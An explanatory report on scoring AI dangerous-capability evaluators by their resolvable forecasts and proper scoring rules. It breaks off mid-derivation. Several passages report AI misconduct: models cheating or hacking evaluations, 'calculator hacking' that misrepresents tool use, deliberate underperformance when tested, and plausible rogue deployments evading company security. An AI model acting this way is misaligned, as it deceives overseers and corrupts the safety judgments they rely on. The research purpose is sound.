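# Scoring AI evaluators on resolvable forecasts of future capabilities

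## Why AI evaluators are seldom graded, and what the proposal would change

AI evaluators are people and organisations that test AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems, and report their judgments. Some work inside the companies that build the models, and others work at outside organisations such as METR, a research nonprofit, or at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers use these judgments to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. Yet hardly anyone finds out how good the judgments are, because the disasters these capabilities could cause are rare and may never happen. One proposal is to have evaluators also state probabilities for outcomes that will become known, such as how the same model will do on a later and harder test, and to grade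 those forecasts.

### What an evaluator delivers

The judgment usually has two parts, which the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body for frontier developers, describes as a capability assessment and a mitigation assessment. A developer's internal team first assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. If it has, the team then assesses whether the protections work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. The Forum notes that what is acceptable depends partly on the deployment context and the broader risk landscape, so the team has to assess conditions outside the model too. Outside evaluators can confirm either part or add independent methods.

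METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, illustrates the conditions evaluators work under. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw text of the model's reasoning, according to METR (2026). METR then began measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR caught this model cheating more often than any public model it had run in the same setup. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up.

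Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort that goes into getting a model to show its best performance through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. A weak attempt supports only a weak guarantee, according to the AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a 2024 essay from the research organisation GovAI, Chan notes that people discovered chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step) only after OpenAI had released GPT-3, and that it brought large, unexpected gains on many tasks. Ordinary tests of GPT-3 before that discovery would therefore have underrated the model.

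According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), developers who argue that a system is safe often rely on two premises. The first is that a model which does not show a capability under test probably cannot do harm with it. The second is that evaluators will see precursors of a dangerous capability before the capability itself arrives. The first is a prediction about what better elicitation would uncover, and the second is a prediction about successor models, meaning later models, from the same developer or another, that take the same test. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that prediction is a core part of evaluation in general, though evaluators rarely spell it out. Universities, for example, look at standardised test scores because they expect the scores to predict how a student will do. Admissions offices can check those predictions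 within a few years, but AI evaluators seldom have theirs checked.

### Why the verdicts go ungraded

An evaluator who calls a model safe to release usually learns little about whether that verdict was correct. If a year passes without a catastrophe, the verdict may have been right, the model may have had a dangerous capability that by luck nobody with bad intentions used, or somebody may have tried to use it and been stopped by the safeguards. These cases look much the same from outside. A verdict of danger is no easier to check, because a developer who responds by withholding the model or adding protections removes the conditions under which the warning could have come true.

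A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about which evaluator's risk estimate is better. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance that a release leads to catastrophe within a year at 1 in 1,000, and another puts it at 1 in 20. They have then given a year without catastrophe probabilities of 0.999 and 0.95, so such a year favours the first evaluator by a factor of only about 1.05, even though their risk estimates differ fiftyfold. Ten such releases without a catastrophe, treated as independent, would still favour the first by less than two to one. A catastrophe would separate the evaluators much faster, but would come too late for the grade to be of much use.

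Slower, more careful studies could check some of the claims behind a verdict, but they tend to arrive late. In a February 2026 post on the lessons of a randomised trial in biology, METR observed that developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four new frontier models came out while that trial was running.

### The proposal

The proposal keeps the verdict and adds three steps. Evaluators first write down probabilities for events that a stated source will resolve by a stated date. Someone then grades those probabilities with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Finally, the full record is made public, including the misses.

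In a hypothetical case, an evaluator cannot get a new model above 60% on a fixed test and concludes that it lacks the capability in question. Next to that conclusion, the evaluator records a 10% chance that an outside team, given three more months, will get the model above 60% on the same test. After three months, the outside team's result settles the forecast.

The 10% forecast states how likely the evaluator thinks a more determined team is to find the capability, information that is missing from "We did not find the capability." This makes the premise about elicitation publicly testable. One result proves little, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But if an evaluator makes fifty such forecasts at 10% and twenty come true, the evaluator has been far too confident in the testing, and a regulator reading the next "safe" verdict would want to know that.

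The forum post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* describes an imaginary financial pundit who keeps saying that something bad is brewing, never says when, and takes credit after every sell-off. The post argues that to earn credit, forecasts must be recorded in advance, clear enough that people agree on whether the event happened, expressed as numbers, and numerous enough to rule out a fluke. An evaluator who writes that a model "may pose significant risks" meets at most the first of these conditions.

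### Where the idea comes from

The method comes from forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities for the same questions and the organisers rank them by accuracy once the outcomes are known. Much of this work goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied the accuracy of expert judgment for decades. His 2005 work suggested that forecasters who wait a long time for feedback make stronger, more theory-driven forecasts, especially the "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea. AI evaluators who judge the risk of catastrophe wait longer for feedback than almost anyone. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project became known for its success in such tournaments, helped by superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy on earlier short-run questions.

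Tournaments of this kind reward accuracy on questions that resolve soon, which may not be the questions that matter. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance, because the questions policymakers most need answered may take decades to settle, while those that settle quickly are of debatable importance. The paper proposes keeping forecasters accountable for short-run accuracy and adding two methods for addressing longer-run questions.

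Reciprocal scoring is one way to grade long-range forecasts early. The organisers randomly split highly accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. They can then grade a forecast about 2050 within days. But the grade measures agreement with other good forecasters, who may all be wrong. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this and want such scores treated as imperfect proxies for accuracy.

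The other device, the conditional tree, bears more directly on evaluators. It breaks a distant outcome into nearer events that would change people's minds about it. For a distant outcome X and a near event A (with A′ meaning that A does not happen), Karger and colleagues measure a question's worth by an "Evidence Ratio":

$$\text{Evidence Ratio}_A=\frac{\left|\,\text{mean}\,p(X|A)-\text{mean}\,p(X|A')\,\right|}{\varepsilon+\tfrac{1}{2}\left[SD(p(X|A))+SD(p(X|A'))\right]}$$

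The means and standard deviations are taken across a panel of forecasters, and ε is a constant in the denominator, treated as negligible in the example below. The ratio is high when learning the answer to A would change the panel's estimate of X a lot and the forecasters roughly agree on the new estimate. Suppose a panel puts the chance of catastrophe at 6% if the outside team gets the model above 60%, and at 2% if it does not, with a standard deviation of two percentage points in each case. The ratio is then about 2. Karger and colleagues also give a deliberately useless question tree, which starts with whether the Red Sox win the 2030 World Series. The estimated chance of AI catastrophe is the same whether or not they win, so the ratio is zero.

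This is a sensible way to throw out irrelevant questions, but it measures what forecasters believe about the link between A and X, and they can agree on a link that does not exist. Karger and colleagues think earlier tournaments suggest that the most useful forecasters will be short-range updaters more than long-range visionaries, and they say that no one yet knows how fast the links between early indicators and distant outcomes fade. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was designed partly to look for a link between short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

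### Versions for AI

The idea of scoring AI evaluators on their forecasts seems to have no single founding paper, though several people have published parts of it. The closest named precursor is the "prediction evaluation" that Chan describes, crediting an earlier blog post with a brief version. In Chan's main example, a developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator. The regulator builds a new, more varied set of tests and describes them to the developer, but does not let the developer run them. The developer predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each test, and the regulator compares the predictions with the results. If the developer barely beats chance, it has shown a poor grasp of how its own results generalise, and the regulator might ask for more testing or block the release.

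Chan raises two doubts about the scheme. A developer unsure how its results generalise could run more tests instead of making predictions. And if everyone turns out to be equally bad at predicting, a regulator would learn little from scoring them individually. The first doubt seems weaker once the forecasts form a lasting record. In the invented example, the outside team's three months of work settle the question for that model, with or without a forecast. The forecast is useful for the next model, when a decision is due in two weeks. The second doubt depends on whether evaluators differ enough in skill to be worth telling apart, which is an empirical question.

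*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which presents a theoretical model of this kind of testing, makes a related suggestion to supplement evaluators' reports with experiments that test the calibration of each estimator they use (how well its stated probabilities match what happens).

Researchers at OpenAI have carried out all three steps for misbehaviour rather than capabilities. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) fed old ChatGPT conversations to GPT-5.4 and used its replies to forecast how often it would misbehave with real users, across 20 categories. They registered their forecasts before release, revised them afterwards but before looking at the outcomes, and scored them with a proper scoring rule. They compared the forecasts with a baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same as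 for the previous model. The forecasts beat this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories but were no better on average. The worst miss concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the measured rate was 35.2. Outsiders could not have learned of this twentyfold miss from an ordinary safety verdict. The researchers also reported a transcription error in their registered figures that had made their method look better than it was.

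The published work closest to the full proposal is economist Jason Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). Abaluck would give evaluators read access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes, and have them forecast disasters at horizons of one to twelve months. In one sample question, they estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. They would also forecast "validation events", such as model release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models and security incidents short of disaster, which resolve often enough to test calibration. The main difference is that Abaluck's evaluators are AI models, with human superforecasters filling in until the models are shown to forecast as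 well.

Abaluck's scheme uses both sorts of question. The validation events are proxy questions, which resolve and are used to judge the evaluator's reliability. The million deaths are a target question, which decision-makers care about but which will not resolve in time to grade anyone. The proposal depends on whether grading can work when evaluators may choose their own questions and would all like to look good, and on whether an evaluator who is accurate about test scores three months out also deserves more trust when forecasting catastrophe.

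## What evaluators would predict, and how each prediction would be settled

Evaluators could forecast five kinds of event: what further work on the same model will show, how a successor model will score on a fixed test, what a trial with human participants will find, whether a developer or public body will change a model's risk level, and what a more thorough evaluation will conclude. Further work on the same model is the most direct check on the evaluator, because an evaluator who writes "we could not get the model to do this" is implicitly predicting that other people could not either, at least with similar effort.

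### Further work on the same model

A usable question has to pin down the model, the test, the effort and the judge. For example:

> The evaluator's best attempt gets model M to solve 42 of the 100 tasks in version 1.0 of a private hacking test. By 31 March 2027, will a named outside team, with six engineer-weeks and $50,000 of computing, get the same version of M to solve 60 or more? Runs in which M cheats count as failures. The team's published report settles the question.

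It helps to ask evaluators for the chances of reaching several scores at several levels of effort. An evaluator might give a 25% chance of completing 50 or more tasks, 10% for 60 or more and 3% for 75 or more, and then answer again for a team with ten times the budget. An evaluator whose estimates hardly change for the bigger team believes that the first test found nearly everything a test could find. A "safe" verdict often depends on that belief, and asking for both sets of estimates is an easy way to record it.

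Getting the answer would usually take a few months. Even a routine evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A team trying to beat that evaluation's result needs longer. In a routine evaluation, staff first try the model on a small practice set and choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate test set, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

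Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives a sense of how much specialists expected better scaffolds to improve on a first test's score. In February 2025 the researchers forecast that by January 2026 the best AI agents would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, with a basic scaffold, and 87% with the best available one. For Cybench, a cybersecurity test, they forecast 55% and 66%. They thought the Cybench gap was smaller probably because few people had tried hard to raise scores on it, so a small gap may only mean that there have not been many expert efforts.

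Results from 2026 are mixed. METR ran models in Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models, and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds. Changing the task made much more difference. In early March, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. In April, the research group Epoch AI reported that the same model had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job Epoch believed would take an engineer weeks. If "weeks" means two 40-hour weeks, that is more than six times the measured horizon.

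The toolkit came from MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch and METR. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. One success on this task shows how much a forecast's outcome depends on the wording of the question. "Will this model score higher on the same test?" and "Will anyone get this model to finish a two-week software job?" could have had different answers in the same spring. But the task is unusually well specified, and one success does not show that METR had tested the model badly in February.

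A reported gain can also be false. METR found that in some apparently successful runs on its longer tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. This is why the sample question has a rule about cheating.

### What a failed retest means

If the outside team finds no gain, the forecast resolves "no", but how much anyone learns about the model depends on the team. Let *q* be the probability that the model can reach 60 tasks with the best possible elicitation, and *d* the probability that the team would discover this if it were true. The correct forecast for the team's result is then *qd*, and after a failed attempt the remaining probability that the model has the ability is

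$$P(\text{ability}\mid\text{no gain found})=\frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}$$

Suppose *q* is 20%. A strong team, with *d* at 90%, should succeed 18% of the time, and its failure lowers the chance that the model has a hidden ability from 20% to about 2%. A team with *d* at 30% should succeed only 6% of the time, and its failure leaves that chance at about 15%. An evaluator who expects a weak retest can therefore forecast "probably no" and score well while being quite wrong about whether the model has the ability.

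The model may also underperform on purpose. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) notes that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them and can choose to behave better, and that capable models may also moderate their performance on other evaluations. METR has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch deliberate underperformance. This matters for scoring because a model that holds back from the evaluator will probably do the same with the outside team. The two results will then agree, and the evaluator will be scored as correct even though both teams underestimated the model.

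More prompting by a second team may not help with that, though further training of the model might. Organisers could also estimate *d* directly by training a copy of some model to hide an ability unless a password appears, handing it over without the password, and seeing whether the team uncovers the ability. An ability hidden this way might be easier or harder to uncover than one a model withholds without such training, so the estimate would be rough, but it would be better than silently assuming that *d* is 1.

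A "yes" needs interpreting too. If the outside team used a standard technique that the evaluator had skipped, the evaluator was careless. If the team used a method invented after the first test, the evaluator can fairly be criticized only for leaving too little room for surprises. The team's report should describe how it got the gain, so that readers can tell which case applies.

### Successor models

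> By 1 July 2027, will any model the developer released to the public before 1 June have solved at least 80 of the 100 tasks in version 1.0 of the test? The test's operator runs every model with the same scaffold and budget, and its results page settles the question.

The delay here is typically six months to a year, including the operator's own backlog. METR warns that significant time can pass between starting a measurement and publishing it.

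Whether evaluators can predict the next model's capabilities bears on the claim that they will see warning signs before a dangerous capability arrives. If an evaluator says today's model is comfortably short of a threshold and gives its successor a 5% chance of crossing it, and the successor then crosses it, the evaluator has misjudged the margin. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) found that forecasts made in January for the end of 2026 already looked too low in early March.

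But a forecaster can do well here with little knowledge of the present model. Apollo Research used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare pairs of AI replies, and then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. This method doesn't require anyone to examine the model. An evaluator whose forecasts are only as accurate as this has shown a fair grasp of the pace of progress, but hasn't shown how good their testing is.

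### Trials with people

A test score shows what a model can do alone. Many dangers depend instead on uplift, meaning how much access to the model improves what people can do. A question about uplift could run:

In a trial, organisers randomly assign engineers to model M or to last year's model, and everyone works on the same task for eight hours. Evaluators predict whether the M group will match the other group's final performance in four hours or less. The trial's preregistered main analysis settles the prediction.

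METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of this kind. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster, with eight hours of active human time. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour performance after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-times speed-up, so the sample question would have narrowly resolved "no". The pilot compared two AI models, so a question about uplift over having no AI would need a group working without AI.

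This kind of prediction usually takes months to settle, and longer when it depends on laboratory work, such as the biology trial discussed later in this report. It tests the inference from "the model scores well" to "the model would help someone", where evaluators have to rely on judgment most.

Trials can also go wrong while they run. A randomised trial by METR found that early-2025 AI models slowed experienced software developers down. METR reports that in the follow-up, some developers declined to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to speed up the work, so the raw data probably understated the real speed-up. Many developers were also running agents on several tasks at once, which made any measure based on time per task less reliable. A forecaster who was right about the real speed-up could have lost points on the published one. Questions about trials should therefore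 set a limit on dropouts above which the result does not count.

### Official risk levels

> By 30 June 2027, will the developer publish a document that places model M above the biological-weapons threshold, as the developer's safety framework defined it on 1 January 2027?

The developer's own documents would show what level it assigned to a model, usually within weeks or months of new evidence. If a public body assigns the level, its register or official notice would show it. The level matters because a higher one can trigger stronger protections or delay a release. But the outcome is poor evidence of how well the evaluator understands the model, because a developer may raise the level out of caution or under public pressure, or keep it low because a change would be expensive. Evaluators who advise on the decision can also help make their own predictions come true.

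Asking whether a developer will reclassify a model is more informative when evaluators also forecast the model's test results. Suppose an evaluator gives a 40% chance that new results will exceed the developer's stated threshold, but only a 10% chance that the developer will reclassify the model. The evaluator apparently thinks the developer would often ignore its own rule, which would interest a regulator however the questions resolve.

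### A second, deeper evaluation

> By 30 September 2027, will a named reviewer with access to the developer's internal records reject the evaluator's conclusion that M could not carry out a week-long intrusion unaided? The reviewer has to answer "reject" or "do not reject".

Reviews of roughly this kind already exist. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk and gave OpenAI input on its risk assessment for gpt-oss-120b, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR's first Frontier Risk Report went further, drawing on internal models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered February and March 2026 and came out in May, so a publication delay of a few months seems realistic.

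In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Someone who had looked only at the index might well have expected those two to pass.

One small experiment tested whether forecasters can predict a careful reviewer's conclusions. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the factual claims in books, chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. She spent three minutes on each and recorded her initial estimate of how true it was as a probability distribution between 0% and 100%. Nineteen forecasters, mostly people interested in forecasting, then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research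 per claim. The organisers paid them according to how much they improved on the group's average. After the forecasts were made, the organisers randomly picked eight of the ten claims, and Van Nostrand spent six hours researching them.

The organisers used a version of the log score, which penalises forecasters for giving a low probability to the actual outcome, so lower is better. The group's average forecast did well, scoring about 0.5, roughly what someone gets for putting 70% on an event that happens. Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates scored about 4, closer to putting 5% on such an event. Paid crowdworkers recruited online also scored about 4, but they had less information because nobody told them who would be judging. Most of the better group's improvement came from the first two predictions on each question.

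The organisers estimated that a forecast from the nineteen forecasters cost about 20% more per question than asking Van Nostrand directly. She had also read the forecasters' sources before judging, with their predictions and opinions removed, so the forecasters may have influenced the answers they were predicting. Eight historical claims judged by one person provide very little evidence about AI evaluation, where the reviewer may need weeks and the developer may control access.

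The random selection is worth copying regardless. Evaluators could forecast a reviewer's conclusion on each of 100 questions, and a public draw, which has to come after the forecasts close, could then pick ten for review. The evaluators would have a reason to take all 100 questions seriously, and the reviewer would do a tenth of the work.

### How a good measure wears out: the time horizon

All five kinds of question need a source that still works on the settling date. METR's time horizon is public, numerical and widely followed, but its history in 2026 shows that a question based on such a source can still fail, even when everyone involved acts in good faith.

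METR starts by estimating how long each task takes a human expert, for most tasks by paying skilled people to attempt it and averaging the successful times. It then runs the AI agent on the tasks and fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a human time *t*:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\ln t)}},\qquad h_{50}=e^{a/b}$$

The fitted numbers *a* and *b* describe one model, and *h*₅₀, its 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

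The crossing point is easy to locate when a model fails about as often as it succeeds on many tasks. Once the model solves nearly all the short tasks, they add almost no information, and the estimate depends on a handful of long ones. The suite had 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, including four that it solved in all six runs. METR had measured human times for only five of the 19 and estimated the rest, whereas in the original suite it had measured them for 148 of 169 tasks.

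The resulting estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap of about 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even if horizons double every four months. METR has warned on its page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

METR also revised its central estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours, published on 20 February, to about 12 hours on 3 March, after finding a modelling mistake. A question about whether the model had a horizon of at least 13 hours would have resolved "yes" in February and "no" after the correction. A five-hour threshold for Claude Opus 4.5 would have caused a similar dispute, because the model's horizon was about 4 hours 48 minutes on METR's first task suite and about 5 hours 20 minutes on the second. *METR Time Horizons* explains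 that the second suite added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones. Estimates of the pace of progress also rose under the second suite.

In November 2026 METR overhauled the measure again, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). On one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays press reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the frontier time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The measure has therefore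 regained some range, but someone now has to decide whether a question written for the January suite can be settled with the November one.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google had released on AI use inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR had not measured those horizons directly. But the gap is large enough that a correct forecast of a benchmark horizon, even one that was cleanly settled, should not be treated as a correct forecast about real work.

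### Writing questions that survive

Asking about raw results instead of a fitted estimate avoids several of these problems. "How many of these 19 listed tasks will the model solve in at least three of six runs?" can be settled without a fitted curve or human timings. Horizon estimates are sensitive to these timings. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

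Questions about growth are more robust than questions about levels, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. But a question about growth should specify the starting point as well as the multiple. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

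If a question has to resolve on a fitted estimate, it should specify the version of the test, set the threshold well away from the current estimate, and specify how long corrections count. A window of sixty days after first publication would have covered the February mistake. The question also needs a fallback in case the operator retires the test. An informal poll of METR's staff about the horizon at the end of 2026 applied only if METR was still reporting something analogous to the current metric. That condition was sensible, but people could dispute what counts as "analogous", so a scored question should name the person who will decide.

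Risk categories can disappear in the same way as tests. If a developer merges its "medium" and "high" levels, questions about moving from one to the other can no longer be resolved. To prevent this, a question can include the old definition and name an independent panel to apply it if the developer no longer does. The panel's view is a weaker source than an official decision, but voiding the question would let a developer cancel awkward forecasts by rewriting its framework.

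Some results are never published. When METR last updated its results page in May 2026, it had no published horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it does not promise to cover every notable model. Deliberate withholding is harder to deal with. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. Question writers can work around such limits by asking about a conclusion the reviewer is free to publish, or by having a trusted third party see the confidential result and announce only "yes" or "no". They should also say beforehand how a question will be settled if no result is published. Treating a missing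 result as "no" rewards optimists whenever bad news stays private, so voiding the question is usually fairer, provided that the evaluator's record shows how many questions were void and why.

Retests can also fail because the model has been withdrawn. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 models when it introduced its second task suite, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Anyone planning to score retests needs the developer to agree to keep the exact model accessible until the settling date.

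A conditional question cannot be scored if its condition is never met. Abaluck's sample forecast, about deaths if OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, never resolves if OpenAI adds the safeguards. A decision-maker may still want that forecast, but for scoring, organisers should choose conditions they can bring about themselves, such as "if the draw selects this model for a three-month review". A random draw also avoids a biased sample. Developers choose safeguards partly by how dangerous a model looks, so the models they release without safeguards are not representative.

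METR has made a prediction that nobody can grade as written. Its Frontier Risk Report concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR added that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible "in the coming months". A gradable version might give the probability that, by 31 March 2027, a named outside team playing the part of the agents will keep an unauthorised process running for seven days at one of the four companies while the company's security staff actively search for it.

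## How proper scoring rules grade predictions, and how many predictions are needed

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number, and a badly chosen rule rewards forecasters for misstating what they believe. One such rule sets the score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, with higher scores better. The *Scores FAQ* from the forecasting platform Metaculus applies this rule to the question of whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who honestly says one in six expects to score 0.72. Saying 5% instead would raise the expected score to 0.80, and saying 0% would raise it to 0.83. Proper scoring rules remove this incentive to exaggerate.

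### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The evaluator who gave an outside team a 10% chance of getting a model above 60% scores 0.81 if the team succeeds and 0.01 if it fails. An evaluator who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. Some versions add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.

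Now suppose the evaluator believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*. The score the evaluator expects is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term, *q*(1 − *q*), is the same whatever the evaluator reports. The report affects only (*p* − *q*)², which is zero when *p* equals *q*. Honest reporting therefore gives the best expected score, and misreporting adds the square of the gap as a penalty. An evaluator who believes 10% but reports 2% expects to score 0.0964 instead of 0.09. The evaluator might accept this small penalty if a client would prefer the lower forecast.

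The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The 10% forecast scores 2.30 if the event happens and 0.11 if it does not. (Some projects use base 2, which multiplies all log scores by 1.44 and changes no ranking.) The expected score is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope is zero where *q*/*p* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which again means *p* = *q*. The cost of misreporting is

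$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The Brier and log scores differ most near 0% and 100%. Under the Brier score, forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% is as bad as forecasting 50.1% when it is 51%, because both forecasts are off by 0.9 percentage points. The log score penalizes the first error nearly 90 times as heavily as the second. That seems closer to what a regulator would want, since the first forecast understates the risk tenfold.

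*The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software package, provides another way to see the difference. Suppose a regulator blocks a release whenever the forecast probability of trouble exceeds some cutoff *c*, and the penalty is *c* for a false alarm and 1 − *c* for a missed danger. Every proper rule for yes-or-no questions amounts to a weighted total of these penalties over all possible cutoffs. The Brier score weights all cutoffs equally, while the log score weights each by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), so a cutoff of 1% counts about 25 times as much as a cutoff of 50%. If regulators would act on a 1% chance, the log score gives more weight to the cutoffs they would use.

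The log score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so Metaculus keeps forecasts on yes-or-no questions between 0.1% and 99.9%. The log score is also sensitive to mistakes in settling questions. If 1% of answers are recorded the wrong way round, an event with a true chance of 0.1% will be recorded as a "yes" about 1.1% of the time, so a forecaster who wants a good score should say 1.1%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a constant error rate can reward forecasters for avoiding extreme probabilities, and cites error rates of 1–5% for one automated way of settling questions.

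Organisers should choose the rule before seeing any results, because proper rules can disagree about who did better. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the true probability is 70% and two forecasters say 79% and 60%. The Brier score favours the first forecaster, and the log score very slightly favours the second.

### Forecasts of numbers

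An evaluator who forecasts several thresholds gets a Brier score for each. The earlier example gave forecasts of 25% for 50 or more tasks, 10% for 60 or more and 3% for 75 or more. If the outside team gets 63, the three Brier scores are 0.5625, 0.81 and 0.0009, which add up to about 1.37. A rival who had said 40%, 25% and 5% would score about 0.93. Adding scores across thresholds gives credit for coming close.

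The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does the same for every possible threshold. The evaluator states a whole distribution, where *F*(*x*) is the probability that the result will be *x* or lower, and the score for an actual result *y* is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when *y* is at or below *x* and 0 otherwise. The score is in the units of the forecast, here tasks. If an evaluator puts all the probability on a single number, the score is the distance from that number to the result, so a prediction of exactly 50 scores 13 when the team gets 63. Another score for distributions, the log score, is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the result. It ignores how close the rest of the forecast was to the result.

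Many people find it easier to state a few quantiles than a whole distribution. Suppose an evaluator says there is a 90% chance that the result will be 60 tasks or fewer. A suitable rule adds a penalty of 0.9 points for each task above 60 and 0.1 points for each task below 60, so the penalty is 2.7 points for a result of 63 and 1 point for a result of 50. Raising the stated figure by one task reduces the penalty by 0.9 if the result is higher and increases it by 0.1 if the result is lower. The expected reduction and increase are equal when the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance of a lower result, so evaluators minimise their expected penalty by stating the figure they believe. For other quantiles, organisers change the two penalties to match.

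### Why calibration is not enough

It is tempting to skip the formulas and just check calibration. That check catches overconfidence, but someone who knows almost nothing can pass it.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary papal conclave of 100 cardinals, in which forecasters estimate each cardinal's chance of becoming pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 wins. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster is more useful but has worse calibration, because 20% of the front-runners win instead of 10%, and none of the others do.

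The Brier score gets this right, and splitting it into parts shows why. Group the forecasts by stated probability, so that *n*ₖ of the *N* forecasts say *p*ₖ and a share *o*ₖ of those come true, and let *ō* be the share of all the events that happen. Then

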